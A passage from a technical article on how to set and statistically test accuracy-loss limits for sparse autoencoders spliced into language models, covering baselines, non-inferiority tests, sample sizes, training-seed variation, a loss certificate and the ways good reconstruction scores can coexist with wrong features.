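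| Delisle and Tan | Qwen-2.5-7B | Variance explained, 99.96%; content variance unexplained, 33.0% | 64 | — | Studying unstable features |
| Zeng and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Loss recovered, 1.03 | 64 | — | Testing a new type of SAE |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | Gemma-2-2B | Reconstruction and interpretability, against partly random SAEs | 80 to 320 | — | Testing whether training helps |
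| Bouchacourt and Brison | Three text-embedding models | NDCG@10, at least 94% of the dense version | 128 or 256 | — | Explaining medical search results |
| Wieciech and colleagues | Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B | Variance explained, within 0.022 of the Gated SAE | 64 | Flags loss recovered below 0.5 | Testing signed features |
| *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* | Two models | Variance explained on the fitting data | K = 1, 2 or 4 | 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, set post hoc | Comparing coordinate systems |

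No row contains an SAE acceptance limit that the researchers set before seeing their results. The values would also be hard to turn into a shared limit. A requirement of 90% variance explained would accept Delisle and Tan's SAE, which misses a third of the content variance. It would also reject some of the SAEs that Wang and colleagues used in an experiment where reconstruction error could not cause the effect.

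### Where does ten percent come from?

The 10% figures in this literature measure different things, and none is a limit on accuracy loss. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* sets a target of 0.90 for explained variance, which leaves at most 10% unexplained. Wang and colleagues report unexplained variance of 0.1 for most of their layers, but they don't require it of any layer. The 90% rule in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* concerns the share of example texts that activate a feature. None of these figures can substitute for a limit on accuracy loss. An SAE can leave 1% of the variance unexplained and still reduce a classifier's accuracy to chance, as the two-coordinate example showed.

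None of these studies derives its threshold either. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* uses 0.90 as the loosest of four targets and doesn't argue for it over the others. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* justifies its threshold by showing that other values give similar results, which is a good reason not to worry about the exact value but doesn't favor the one chosen. Wang and colleagues justify theirs only by precedent.

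A rule such as "under ten percent accuracy loss" is therefore best treated as a convention unless whoever applies it can give a source or a reason. Such a limit may have been derived in another paper for its own task, particularly in a field such as biology or medical imaging, where a loss of accuracy can have known consequences. That derivation would not automatically justify the same limit for a language model.

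The aircraft classifier labels 92.2% of its test images correctly. Under the conventional relative limit of ten percent, an SAE could lower that accuracy to 83.0%, more than doubling the errors, and still pass.

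## How should the size of the permitted loss be chosen?

A limit on accuracy loss is justified if a larger loss would undermine the claim that the SAE is meant to support. No single percentage does this for every claim, but a researcher can derive a limit for each one:

1. State the claim that the SAE has to support.
2. Choose a behaviour of the base model that bears on the claim.
3. Measure reference points for that behaviour, such as the model's own score and its score with the mean activation in place of the real one.
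4. Fix the largest permitted loss and the largest permitted L0 together.
5. Test the SAE on data that played no part in the earlier steps.

The order matters because anyone who has already seen an SAE's score can pick a limit that it passes.

### Choosing the behaviour

Average loss on general text is easy to measure but may be largely unrelated to the claim being tested. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* proves that two reconstructions can have the same MSE and the same L0 while each preserves a quantity that the other distorts. A claim about how a model handles grammar therefore needs a test of grammar.

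In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) start from a task in which GPT2-small has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the correct answer is "Mary". They measure the difference between the log-probabilities of the two names, which can show a partial loss of performance even when the model's answer doesn't change.

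They also built a dictionary by hand to see how well a sparse description could do. For each name in each role, and for each order of the names, they computed a vector by averaging the activations of the matching prompts and subtracting the overall mean. Adding the three relevant vectors to the overall mean approximates any activation in the task. These reconstructions preserved the model's performance well, while SAEs trained on the task did significantly worse and SAEs trained on general web text did worse still. A good description with three active features evidently exists, but without the handmade dictionary, a researcher might have blamed the SAEs' shortfall on the task.

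### Reference points

The permitted loss should be a small part of the loss caused by replacing the model's activations with their mean. A limit based only on the original model's score can be too loose. If the replacement lowers the score by only 4 points, a 5-point limit would accept an SAE that always outputs the mean.

A tougher comparison uses principal components. If the SAE has 64 active features, the researcher can splice in a reconstruction from the top 64 principal components and measure the loss. PCA uses the same 64 directions for every input, while the SAE can use a different 64 of its thousands of features each time. The SAE should therefore give a much lower loss, and a slightly lower one is poor evidence that its features are useful. As a similar baseline, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on the task with the feature directions frozen at their random starting values, then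 tried to change the model's answers by editing a few features. These SAEs did much worse than ordinary task-trained ones, but about as well as SAEs trained on web text.

Retraining the base model from different random seeds shows how much its score varies by chance. If accuracy typically moves by half a point between seeds, a splicing loss of half a point is hard to object to in a claim about models of this kind in general. The loss is still an error if the claim is about one particular set of weights, because two models with equal accuracy can get different questions wrong.

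Comparison with a smaller model of the same family shows how much ability a loss represents. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* reports the accuracy of three Gemma 2 models before and after splicing in an SAE, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on HellaSwag, where the model must pick the likeliest continuation of a short passage.

| Model | MMLU, original → spliced | HellaSwag, original → spliced |
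|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.3% → 44.2% | 55.0% → 50.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% → 64.2% | 61.2% → 58.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.1% → 70.9% | 65.3% → 61.0% |

On MMLU, the 27B model loses 1.2 points and stays ahead of the original 9B model. On HellaSwag, it loses 4.3 points, which puts it level with the 9B model. So a researcher can't rely on this SAE to explain what the 27B model does better than the 9B model on HellaSwag, even though the relative loss is under 7%. The 9B model loses 5.8 points on MMLU but keeps most of its 20.7-point lead over the 2B model.

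### The loss beside the effect to be explained

Suppose a base model scores 80% on a task and the spliced model scores 72%. When a researcher sets one feature to zero, the spliced model drops to 69%. This is weak evidence that the base model relies on the feature for 3 points of its score, because the SAE's own error lowers the score by 8 points.

One reply is that the 72% and the 69% both include the SAE's error, so the error cancels when we compare them. The aircraft study made its comparisons within the SAE for this reason. Whether the error really cancels depends on a fourth score, which comes from subtracting the feature's contribution from the original activation and leaving everything else alone. The four scores are related as follows:

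effect in base model = effect in spliced model + (splicing loss with the feature − splicing loss without it)

Here the splicing loss with the feature is 8 points. There are several possibilities for the fourth score:

| Base model without the feature | Splicing loss without the feature | Effect in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 8 points | 3 points |
| 80% | 11 points | 0 points |
| 72% | 3 points | 8 points |

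In the top row, the error cancels and the reply is correct. In the middle row, the base model doesn't need the feature. This could happen if the activation held the same information twice and the SAE dropped one copy, leaving the spliced model dependent on the other. In the bottom row, the feature matters more than it appears to in the spliced model, perhaps because splicing had already spoiled most of the answers that depended on it.

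So a comparison within the SAE can be informative despite a large loss, but the researcher has to run the fourth condition to find out whether it is. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) sets the same standard for models whose MLPs have been replaced by sparse approximations: a perturbation should have the same effect in the replacement as in the original. A researcher with hundreds of features to study could reasonably check a random sample.

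The equation also gives a way to set the limit. If splicing lowers accuracy by 0 to 1 point both with and without the feature, the feature's effects in the spliced and base models can differ by at most 1 point. A 3-point effect in the spliced model then means an effect of 2 to 4 points in the base model. If splicing can lower accuracy by 0 to 8 points, the effect in the base model could be anywhere from −5 to 11 points.

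A permitted loss of about a third of the expected effect seems sensible for claiming that a feature matters, with a lower limit for claiming exactly how much it matters. A pilot run on separate data can provide an estimate of the expected effect. Sampling error adds to this loss and may be just as large when the effect is a few points.

### Fixing sparsity at the same time

Without a cap on L0, a researcher whose SAE exceeds the permitted loss can often meet the limit by training another with more active features, as the CLIP SAEs showed. Meeting the limit then no longer shows that a short description is enough.

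A cap can also be too tight. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data with known features and compared them with an SAE that had exactly those features. When L0 was below the true number of active features, the trained SAEs had lower reconstruction error than this SAE did, even though their features were mixtures of the true ones.

For example, suppose two true features point along perpendicular directions a and b, each with strength 1. Both are active on 80% of inputs, and only one is active on the rest. If the SAE can use only one feature per input, the correct SAE must leave out a or b on 80% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.8. An SAE with a single feature halfway between a and b reconstructs those inputs perfectly and has an error of 0.5 on the others, for an average of 0.1. A limit of 0.2 would reject the correct SAE and accept the wrong one. If the SAE can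 use two features per input, the correct SAE has no error.

The number of features a person can read is a poor reason by itself for choosing a particular cap on L0. Nobody knows the true L0 of a real network, so it is safer to choose two or three caps in advance and check whether the conclusion holds at each.

### Losses over several layers

Many explanations involve more than one layer. Suppose each of 12 layers has an SAE, and each SAE keeps 98% of the accuracy that the model would otherwise have. If the losses multiply, the model keeps 0.98¹² ≈ 78% of its accuracy with all 12 in place. For the model to keep 90%, each SAE would have to keep 0.9^(1/12) ≈ 99.1%.

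The losses from two SAEs used together may not multiply, so the combined loss needs to be measured. It may be smaller than multiplying would give, since the second SAE does little further harm if it drops the same information as the first. It may also be larger, because the second SAE receives activations that the first has distorted and that look unlike its training data.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* inserted several Llama Scope SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B at once. The cross-entropy was 3.55 with three SAEs, almost 10 with five and 7.83 with seven. With five, the model did worse than a predictor that uses only the frequency of each token. Seven SAEs did less harm than five, so the loss doesn't depend only on the number of SAEs. The five were at every sixth layer from 6 to 30 and the seven at every fourth layer from 4 to 28, so the choice of layers probably matters a lot.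 The only safe test is to insert all the SAEs that the explanation uses and apply the limit to the loss they cause together.

### Adding the error back

Researchers who trace circuits, the chains of components behind a particular behaviour, often avoid this damage by keeping the SAE's error, the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) treats the error as an extra node in the circuit alongside the features, so the outputs match the original model's exactly, however bad the SAE is. Even an SAE that always output zero would have no accuracy loss, because the error would be the whole activation. A limit on accuracy loss is therefore useless here, and the SAE has to be judged by how much of the behaviour passes through the errors.

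In Pythia-70M, the reconstruction errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues studied how the model matches verbs to subjects, and scored each circuit by setting everything outside the circuit to its mean value. Their score, faithfulness, works like loss recovered with a mean baseline. It is 0 if the circuit does no better than setting everything to its mean, and 1 if the circuit matches the full model.

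Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, but some of them were error nodes. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited the score any circuit could reach. Removing the attention and MLP errors did less harm. The 86-node circuit interpreted in detail has a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it accounts for only part of the model's performance even with its error nodes included.

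Another of their results is more favourable to SAEs. Removing just a few of a circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with all the errors left in place, so the errors evidently didn't contain enough information to do the task on their own. Makelov and colleagues test for this directly by replacing the reconstruction with its average while keeping the error. If the model can still do the task, the SAE has missed information that matters.

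Work on larger models mostly uses transcoders instead of SAEs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) replace the MLPs of language models with cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With error corrections added and attention patterns frozen, the replacement reproduces the original model's activations on a given prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that in such models the match holds only for that prompt, because the errors come from it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the match includes computation assigned to the errors, so it can't count as evidence that the features are right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that without the corrections, the replacement's top prediction matches the original's on only about 50% of prompts.

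*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses two scores to which a limit could be applied in this setting. The completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming influence that comes from nodes other than errors, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that never passes through an error.

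The replacement score is usually harder to satisfy than completeness, because small gaps compound along a path. If 80% of the influence at each of three successive steps comes from features, completeness is 80%, but only 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the influence can be traced all the way back through features. Completeness could therefore support a claim about one step, but a claim about the whole path from input to output needs the replacement score.

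### Matching the test data to the use

An SAE can pass on one kind of text and fail on another. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on The Pile (a large mixed text collection), FineWeb (filtered web pages), or text the base model generated from an empty prompt. They then spliced each SAE into its base model and measured cross-entropy on five text collections. The SAEs trained on FineWeb increased cross-entropy significantly more than those trained on the model's own text, and their results varied more between collections. SAEs trained on The Pile did about as well as those trained on the model's own text.

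Cho and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the reconstructed activations, and the SAEs trained on self-generated text gave the best results in 12 of 18 comparisons. This gives their method some support, but the good results from The Pile suggest that broad coverage may matter more than having the model write the text. The cross-dataset results come from one SAE seed per setting. Training data changed how well an SAE performed on unfamiliar text, so an SAE that passes validation on one collection may not pass on another.

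O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Their SAEs explained 15–20% more variance on medical text than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs at similar L0, and recovered more of the loss. A hospital that relied on Gemma Scope's scores on general text would therefore overestimate how much of its own text those SAEs capture.

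The medical SAEs would also need a new test before use on doctors' notes. About 94% of their training examples come from a single collection of medical entrance exam questions in a fixed multiple-choice format, and doctors' notes look quite different. Anyone who plans to use an SAE on notes should check that it meets the loss limit on notes, and should test it separately on ordinary text if they plan to use it there too.

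### Limits for each group

Even on the right data, an average can hide a group on which the model fails. Marks and colleagues' results are an example, though they deleted features instead of splicing in reconstructions. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. In one version they then deleted 55 features that a person had judged irrelevant to the profession, and in another they deleted the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Both versions classified 88.5% of a balanced test set correctly. On the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession, the first scored 76.0% and the second 62.9%. Both versions would meet a minimum of 85% on average, but only the first would meet a minimum of 70% in every group.

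The more classes there are, the less a failure on one of them lowers the average accuracy. If the aircraft classifier's 70 families were equally common in the test set, splicing could reduce accuracy on one family from 92% to zero while lowering overall accuracy by only 1.3 points. A researcher who wants to explain how the model recognises that family needs a separate limit on its loss of accuracy.

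## How much test data does a pass require, and what can it guarantee?

A limit on accuracy loss applies to all inputs of a certain kind, but a researcher can only measure the loss on a sample of them. An SAE that loses 8 points on the test set might lose 6 or 11 across all such inputs. If the rule is that the measured loss must be under 10 points, an SAE whose true loss is 10 points will pass about half the time.

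### The non-inferiority test

Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper treatment is not much worse than the standard one. They use a non-inferiority test, which assumes that the new treatment is unacceptably worse and checks whether the data rule this out. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) describes the test for two classifiers that answer the same items. For an SAE, the two classifiers are the original model and the spliced one. The SAE passes if the upper confidence bound on its loss is below the limit. With a one-sided 95% bound, an SAE whose true loss equals the limit passes 5% of the time.

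The loss is the share of answers lost minus the share gained. Since both models answer the same items, these two shares also give the standard error:

standard error = √[(share lost + share gained − loss²) / N]

upper bound = loss + 1.645 × standard error

Suppose the base model gets 400 of 500 items right. Splicing in the SAE turns 50 of these wrong and 10 others right, so accuracy falls from 80% to 72%. The loss is 8 points with a standard error of 1.5 points. The upper bound on the loss is 10.5 points, so the SAE does not meet a 10-point limit. With 2,000 items and the same rates of change, the standard error halves, the upper bound drops to 9.2 points, and the SAE passes.

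Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of items would give a bound of 12.4 points with 500 items and 10.2 with 2,000, so the SAE would fail at both sizes. The bound also depends on how many answers change. If 100 of the 500 items went from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right, the loss would still be 8 points, but the bound would be 12.1.

With a relative limit of ten percent, by contrast, no amount of data at these rates would let the spliced model pass, because it keeps 72/80 = 90% of the original accuracy, which is exactly on the limit. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, a breast screening study, used this kind of rule, requiring the lower confidence bound on the ratio of the two scores to be above 0.9. It cited earlier screening studies for the 10% margin.

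### How many items?

The closer the true loss is to the limit, the more items the test needs. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of meeting a 10-point limit, assuming splicing changes whether the answer is right on 12% of items.

| True loss | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 290 |
| 7 points | 790 |
| 8 points | 1,760 |
| 9 points | 6,920 |

Very strict limits require a lot of test data even for a good SAE. With the same 12% of answers changing, an SAE that causes no net loss needs about 7,400 items for an 80% chance of meeting a 1-point limit. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares decision models on 2,000 items, fixed its margin at 2 points in advance, on the grounds that this was the smallest difference the test set could detect. It recommends a smaller margin where mistakes have serious consequences, which would require more data.

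Setting a separate limit for each group requires enough test items in every group. If a group has 50 test items and splicing changes none of the answers, the upper bound on the share of answers lost is still 5.8%, because with a true rate of 5.8%, all 50 would stay unchanged one time in twenty.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, suggest saving effort by dropping items whose answers rarely change. They reran the base model with some randomness and found that the answers to nearly half the items in a large benchmark never changed. Dropping these items works for detecting damage from compression, which is their purpose, but it's risky for a non-inferiority test because the dropped items contained 11 to 14% of the changes that compression caused. The researcher would also have to divide the net number of answers lost by the full number of items,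 since dividing by only the remaining items would overstate the loss.

### "No significant difference" is not a pass

Kübler and colleagues' own test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the compressed model is as accurate as the original and flagging it only if the data show otherwise. If this were used as an acceptance test for SAEs, an SAE that lowers accuracy would be more likely to pass on a smaller test set. For example, if an SAE changes 4 of 50 answers from right to wrong and 1 from wrong to right, the test does not flag it (p = 0.19), but the upper bound on its accuracy loss is about 13 percentage points.

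With a lot of data, a test can detect even a small loss in accuracy. On 25,282 items, Kübler and colleagues found that running part of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at lower precision lowered accuracy by 0.79 points. The p-value was about 0.00002, although the upper bound on the loss was only 1.1 points. An SAE with the same result would be measurably worse than the original but well within a 2-point limit.

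Researchers often mistake a non-significant difference for equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports on equivalence, 59 of which claimed it based on a non-significant test.

Kübler and colleagues also found that 1.3% of answers changed between right and wrong when they ran the same model again, and up to 2.8% when they changed the hardware or software. Rounding errors cause these changes. A researcher who sets a limit on changed answers should run the original model twice to measure how many change without the SAE.

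### Items that are not independent

The standard error above assumes that the items are independent. Suppose the 2,000 items are 400 passages with five questions each. If the five answers for a passage always changed together, the test would effectively have only 400 items, and the upper bound would be 10.8 points instead of 9.2. Hong and colleagues account for this by adding up the results within each cluster (here, a passage) and computing the standard error from the differences between clusters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for language model evaluations that account for both pairing and clustering.

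Clustering matters even more for cross-entropy, because neighbouring tokens in a text are closely related. A test on a million tokens from 500 documents may be much less precise than a test on a million independent tokens. The simplest safe approach is to average the loss within each document and treat each document as one item.

### Choosing the best of many SAEs

Researchers often train several SAEs and keep the one with the best score. If they choose and validate it on the same test set, its score will be too good. Suppose 20 SAEs all have a true loss of exactly 10 points and the standard error is 1.5 points. If their errors are independent, the best of them will appear to lose about 7.2 points on average, and there is a 64% chance that at least one passes the non-inferiority test. SAEs tested on the same items share some of their error, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

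The best remedy is to choose the SAE on one set of items and validate it on another, because the ordinary bound is then valid. If there is only one set, the researcher can divide the 5% error rate by the number of candidates. For 20 SAEs, this raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.807. In the 2,000-item example, the bound rises from 9.2 to 10.1 points, so the SAE that passed as the only candidate fails when it is chosen as the best of 20.

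Noisy measures make choosing the best SAE unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four variants of one SAE design with three random seeds each and scored them on SAEBench. On several of the tests, a different variant scored best for each seed. The reconstruction measures distinguished the variants much better.

Adding test items until the SAE passes is another form of selection, because it gives the SAE many chances to pass by luck. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* provides bounds for interpretability experiments that remain valid however often the researcher looks at the results, and Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* does the same for tests of individual features. Without such a method, the researcher should fix the number of items in advance.

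### Variation between training seeds

A bound computed from test items applies to one trained SAE. A claim about a training method must also account for variation between training runs, which can't be measured by testing one SAE on more items. Suppose five SAEs trained with different seeds lose 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 points. The average loss is 8 points, with a standard error of 0.71. With only five values, the multiplier is 2.13 instead of 1.645, so the upper bound on the method's average loss is 9.5 points. The method meets a 10-point limit on average, but one of the five SAEs lost 10 points, so each SAE intended for use still needs its own test.

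*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) bases its non-inferiority decisions on a bound over five training seeds, not on the average alone. When comparing the trained models with the original, it resamples both the seeds and the test prompts. This is a good approach for SAEs too, because five SAEs tested on the same items share some sampling error that the spread between them doesn't show.

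There is some evidence that fidelity scores vary little between seeds. Braun and colleagues found similar results for two seeds at three layers of GPT2-small. But two seeds are too few for a useful bound, because the multiplier would be 6.3. With so few seeds, it is also easy to miss occasional failures like the 3 failed runs in 24 that Wieciech and colleagues reported.

Features vary much more across seeds than scores do. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two SAEs on Llama 3 8B that differed only in their seed shared just 30% of their features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that removing features that recur in nearly every run damaged the outputs far more than removing four times as many that rarely recur. A score therefore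 mostly reflects the stable features, which helps explain how it can stay steady when other features change. This also means that a pass is weak evidence about any unstable feature.

### A certificate based on the spliced model

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal offer a different kind of formal guarantee. They use the spliced model to put an upper bound, which they call a certificate, on the original model's loss. They treat a low enough bound as evidence that the SAE preserves the model's predictions.

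The loss is cross-entropy in bits per token, averaged over sequences of 32 tokens. Ordinary cross-entropy has no maximum, so they mix the model's probabilities half and half with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. This keeps the loss within a range of width Δ, which is about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the SAE on 2.24 million tokens of calibration text and collect every feature that is ever among the 64 strongest. This set is the feature pool.
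2. On N separate sequences, splice in reconstructions that use only features from the pool. The average loss is the proxy risk, R̂.
3. On the same sequences, splice in the unrestricted SAE and average the absolute difference between its loss and the original model's. This is the reconstruction-loss gap, ε̂.
4. Find the share of sequences that need a feature outside the pool. This is the support mismatch, η̂.

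Theorem 1 then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the original model's true average loss is at most

R̂ + ε̂ + Δη̂ + 2Δ√(ln(3/δ) / 2N) + Δ√(ln(6/δ) / 2N)

The original model's loss is at most the spliced model's loss plus the gap between them, which explains R̂ + ε̂. Restricting the SAE to the pool changes nothing on sequences that the pool covers, and changes the loss by at most Δ on the rest, which explains Δη̂. The square roots allow for sampling error in the three measured quantities and come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how much the average of bounded values is likely to differ from its true mean. The first root is doubled because the proxy risk and the mismatch each need the same allowance.

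For 10,000 sequences at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the first sampling term is 0.0286Δ and the second is 0.0155Δ. Their sum is about 0.044Δ, or 0.75 bits for Llama-3-8B. Halving that sum would take 40,000 sequences.

### Results for three models

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate non-vacuous if it is below the loss, in bits per token, of a predictor that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With 10,000 sequences, the certificates for all three of their main SAEs are well below that loss.

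| Model | Layer | Original loss | Spliced loss | Certificate | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 7.19 | 7.39 | 8.28 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 12 | 5.94 | 6.41 | 7.72 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | 30 | 5.29 | 6.21 | 7.92 | 16.97 |

They also compute a stricter certificate, whose allowance for the proxy risk holds for every possible pool of the same size at once. It first became non-vacuous at about 2,000 sequences for GPT-2 Small, 3,000 for Gemma-2B and 5,000 for Llama-3-8B. They acknowledge that, because they checked many sample sizes, these first crossings don't carry a 95% guarantee. They also say the stricter certificate isn't statistically necessary when the pool is fixed in advance.

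The mismatch term can dominate the result even when the SAE doesn't change. Using an eighth of the calibration text raised the Llama mismatch from 0.3% to 24.7% and the certificate from 7.92 to 12.05 bits. In another test, removing features that had appeared fewer than 20 times in calibration changed the spliced loss by only 0.0001 bits. The certificate still rose to 14.78 bits, because the theorem assigns the full 17 bits to every sequence that requires a missing feature.

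### The layer study and the downstream tasks

In Llama-3-8B, the certificate depended heavily on where the SAE was placed. The table shows the gap, how often the original and spliced models had the same top prediction, how many sequences the stricter certificate needed, and how many points of accuracy the model lost on HellaSwag, PIQA, and WinoGrande. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and WinoGrande tests what a word in a sentence refers to.

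| Layer | Gap (bits) | Same top prediction | Sequences needed | HellaSwag | PIQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 0.8% | Never | 36.1 | 31.7 | 20.2 |
| 8 | 9.86 | 0.0% | Never | 38.2 | 31.8 | 19.6 |
| 12 | 6.84 | 14.7% | Never | 32.8 | 30.2 | 17.9 |
| 16 | 5.45 | 18.1% | Never | 23.1 | 20.7 | 14.4 |
| 20 | 3.45 | 36.2% | 450,000 | 19.3 | 16.9 | 14.5 |
| 24 | 2.61 | 46.6% | 150,000 | 9.3 | 6.8 | 5.9 |
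| 28 | 2.56 | 49.6% | 90,000 | 7.2 | 4.2 | 11.3 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 67.0% | 10,000 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 8.6 |

To find out why early layers did worse, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the original and spliced models one or more layers after the splice. Early SAEs caused more immediate damage than late ones, and later layers then amplified it, whereas the damage from late SAEs hardly grew. The differences between layers were much weaker in GPT-2 Small.

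Part of the failure at early layers may come from the test setup. The Llama SAEs were designed for 192 active features, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested the layers with only 64 so that all three models would have the same L0. At layer 30, cutting the active features from 128 to 16 raised the number of sequences needed for the stricter certificate from about 1,000 to about 774,000.

An SAE can have a non-vacuous certificate even when task accuracy falls sharply. The SAE at layer 20 has one, although accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 63.4% to 44.1%. Guessing among HellaSwag's four answers scores 25%, so the model lost half of its accuracy above chance. The corresponding losses were 56% on PIQA and 71% on WinoGrande. Under Theorem 1, without the stricter allowance, about 300 sequences with the same measured values would have been enough for a non-vacuous certificate.

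The other two models also show why the certificate can't replace a limit on accuracy loss. Gemma-2B lost 9.2 points on HellaSwag, 6.6 on PIQA and 6.4 on WinoGrande. GPT-2 Small lost 1 point on HellaSwag and PIQA and gained 0.7 on WinoGrande, but its original WinoGrande score was 51%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

### What the certificate covers

The uniform guess is a very weak standard for a language model. When splicing raises the loss on nearly every sequence, the certificate counts the increase twice, once in the proxy risk and once in the gap. With unlimited data and a pool that covers everything, the certificate is therefore close to the original loss plus twice the gap. For Llama-3-8B, this stays below the uniform guess as long as the gap is under about 5.8 bits per token. An SAE could divide the smoothed probability of the correct token by more than 50, on average,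 and still have a non-vacuous certificate.

The certificate is also a looser bound on the original model's loss than necessary. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the original model gives 5.50 bits for Llama-3-8B with 10,000 sequences, compared with 7.92 through the SAE. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal agree that the direct bound is better for that purpose, but correctly reply that it contains no information about the SAE. However, the weak standard hardly tests the SAE's contribution to the certificate.

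The certificate applies only to text like the test sequences. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replaced 15% of the tokens at random, the certificates remained non-vacuous, but they became vacuous when all the tokens were random.

Their shuffling control comes closest to testing individual features, which the certificate is not meant to cover. They used one fixed random rearrangement to assign each feature's strength to another feature's direction, leaving the number and strengths of the active features unchanged. The gap increased substantially in all three models, so the match between strengths and directions matters for reconstruction. But as they point out, shuffling could also increase the gap for a learned dictionary with no interpretable features. For example, shuffling the axes of PCA would ruin its reconstructions.

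A researcher can estimate how much damage the SAE does by bounding the gap itself. For Llama-3-8B at layer 30, the measured gap is 0.92 bits per token. With 10,000 sequences, a one-sided Hoeffding bound adds 0.21, so the true gap is at most 1.12 bits per token with 95% confidence. Comparing this bound with a limit fixed in advance is a non-inferiority test on the loss, which an SAE can fail even if it is much better than a uniform guess.

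## Can an SAE pass these tests and still have the wrong features?

Yes, and the simplest example needs no training. It has two features for each number in an activation, one pointing up that number's axis and one pointing down it. For the activation (3, −2), the encoder switches on "first number, up" with a strength of 3 and "second number, down" with a strength of 2. The decoder adds these up and returns exactly (3, −2). This works for every activation, because any number x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

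This axis dictionary has an MSE of 0, explains 100% of the variance and leaves every output of the base model unchanged. It would meet any limit on accuracy loss, for every group and with any amount of test data. But its features are the original numbers under new names, so they explain nothing about the model. Rotating the axes gives another dictionary with the same perfect scores, and there are infinitely many rotations. At most one of these dictionaries could match what the model represents.

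A limit on L0 rules out all of these. With 768 numbers per activation, the axis dictionary has 1,536 features, and about 768 of them are active at once.

### A wrong dictionary can be sparser than the right one

Suppose a model adds a direction a to the activation of every word that starts with S, and also a perpendicular direction b if the word is "short". The correct dictionary contains a and b, so it uses two active features for "short". A dictionary containing a and a + b uses only one for any word. Both reconstruct every activation exactly, but the wrong one has a lower L0 and a lower L1 penalty. If a and b each have a strength of 1, the feature activations for "short" add up to 2 in the correct dictionary and √2 ≈ 1.41 in the wrong one.

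*SAEBench* calls this feature absorption and predicts it wherever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". In the example, the feature for words that start with S does not activate on "short". A researcher who deleted that feature to remove information about first letters would miss "short", and the reconstruction scores would not show the problem.

### Good reconstruction with almost no true features

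*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial 100-dimensional activations to test how often trained SAEs learn the wrong features. The activations were built from 3,200 known directions chosen at random, with an average of 20 active at once. The SAEs had 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, so their size and sparsity matched the data exactly.

The study compared ordinary TopK SAEs with three other designs. BatchTopK keeps the strongest features across a whole batch of inputs, so the number per input can vary. JumpReLU switches a feature on only above a learned threshold. Matryoshka SAEs must reconstruct the activation several times, using larger and larger subsets of their features. The study counted a true direction as recovered if some SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. This is unlikely to happen by chance, since the closest of 3,200 random directions would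 typically score about 0.35.

When all the true features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while TopK recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

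The study found a similar mismatch at higher scores in SAEs of the same designs trained on the larger artificial dataset from *SynthSAEBench*. The mismatch is therefore not limited to the SAEs that scored 67 to 71%, all of which a 90% threshold would have rejected. Recovery here is the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest match.

| Design | Active features | Variance explained | Recovery |
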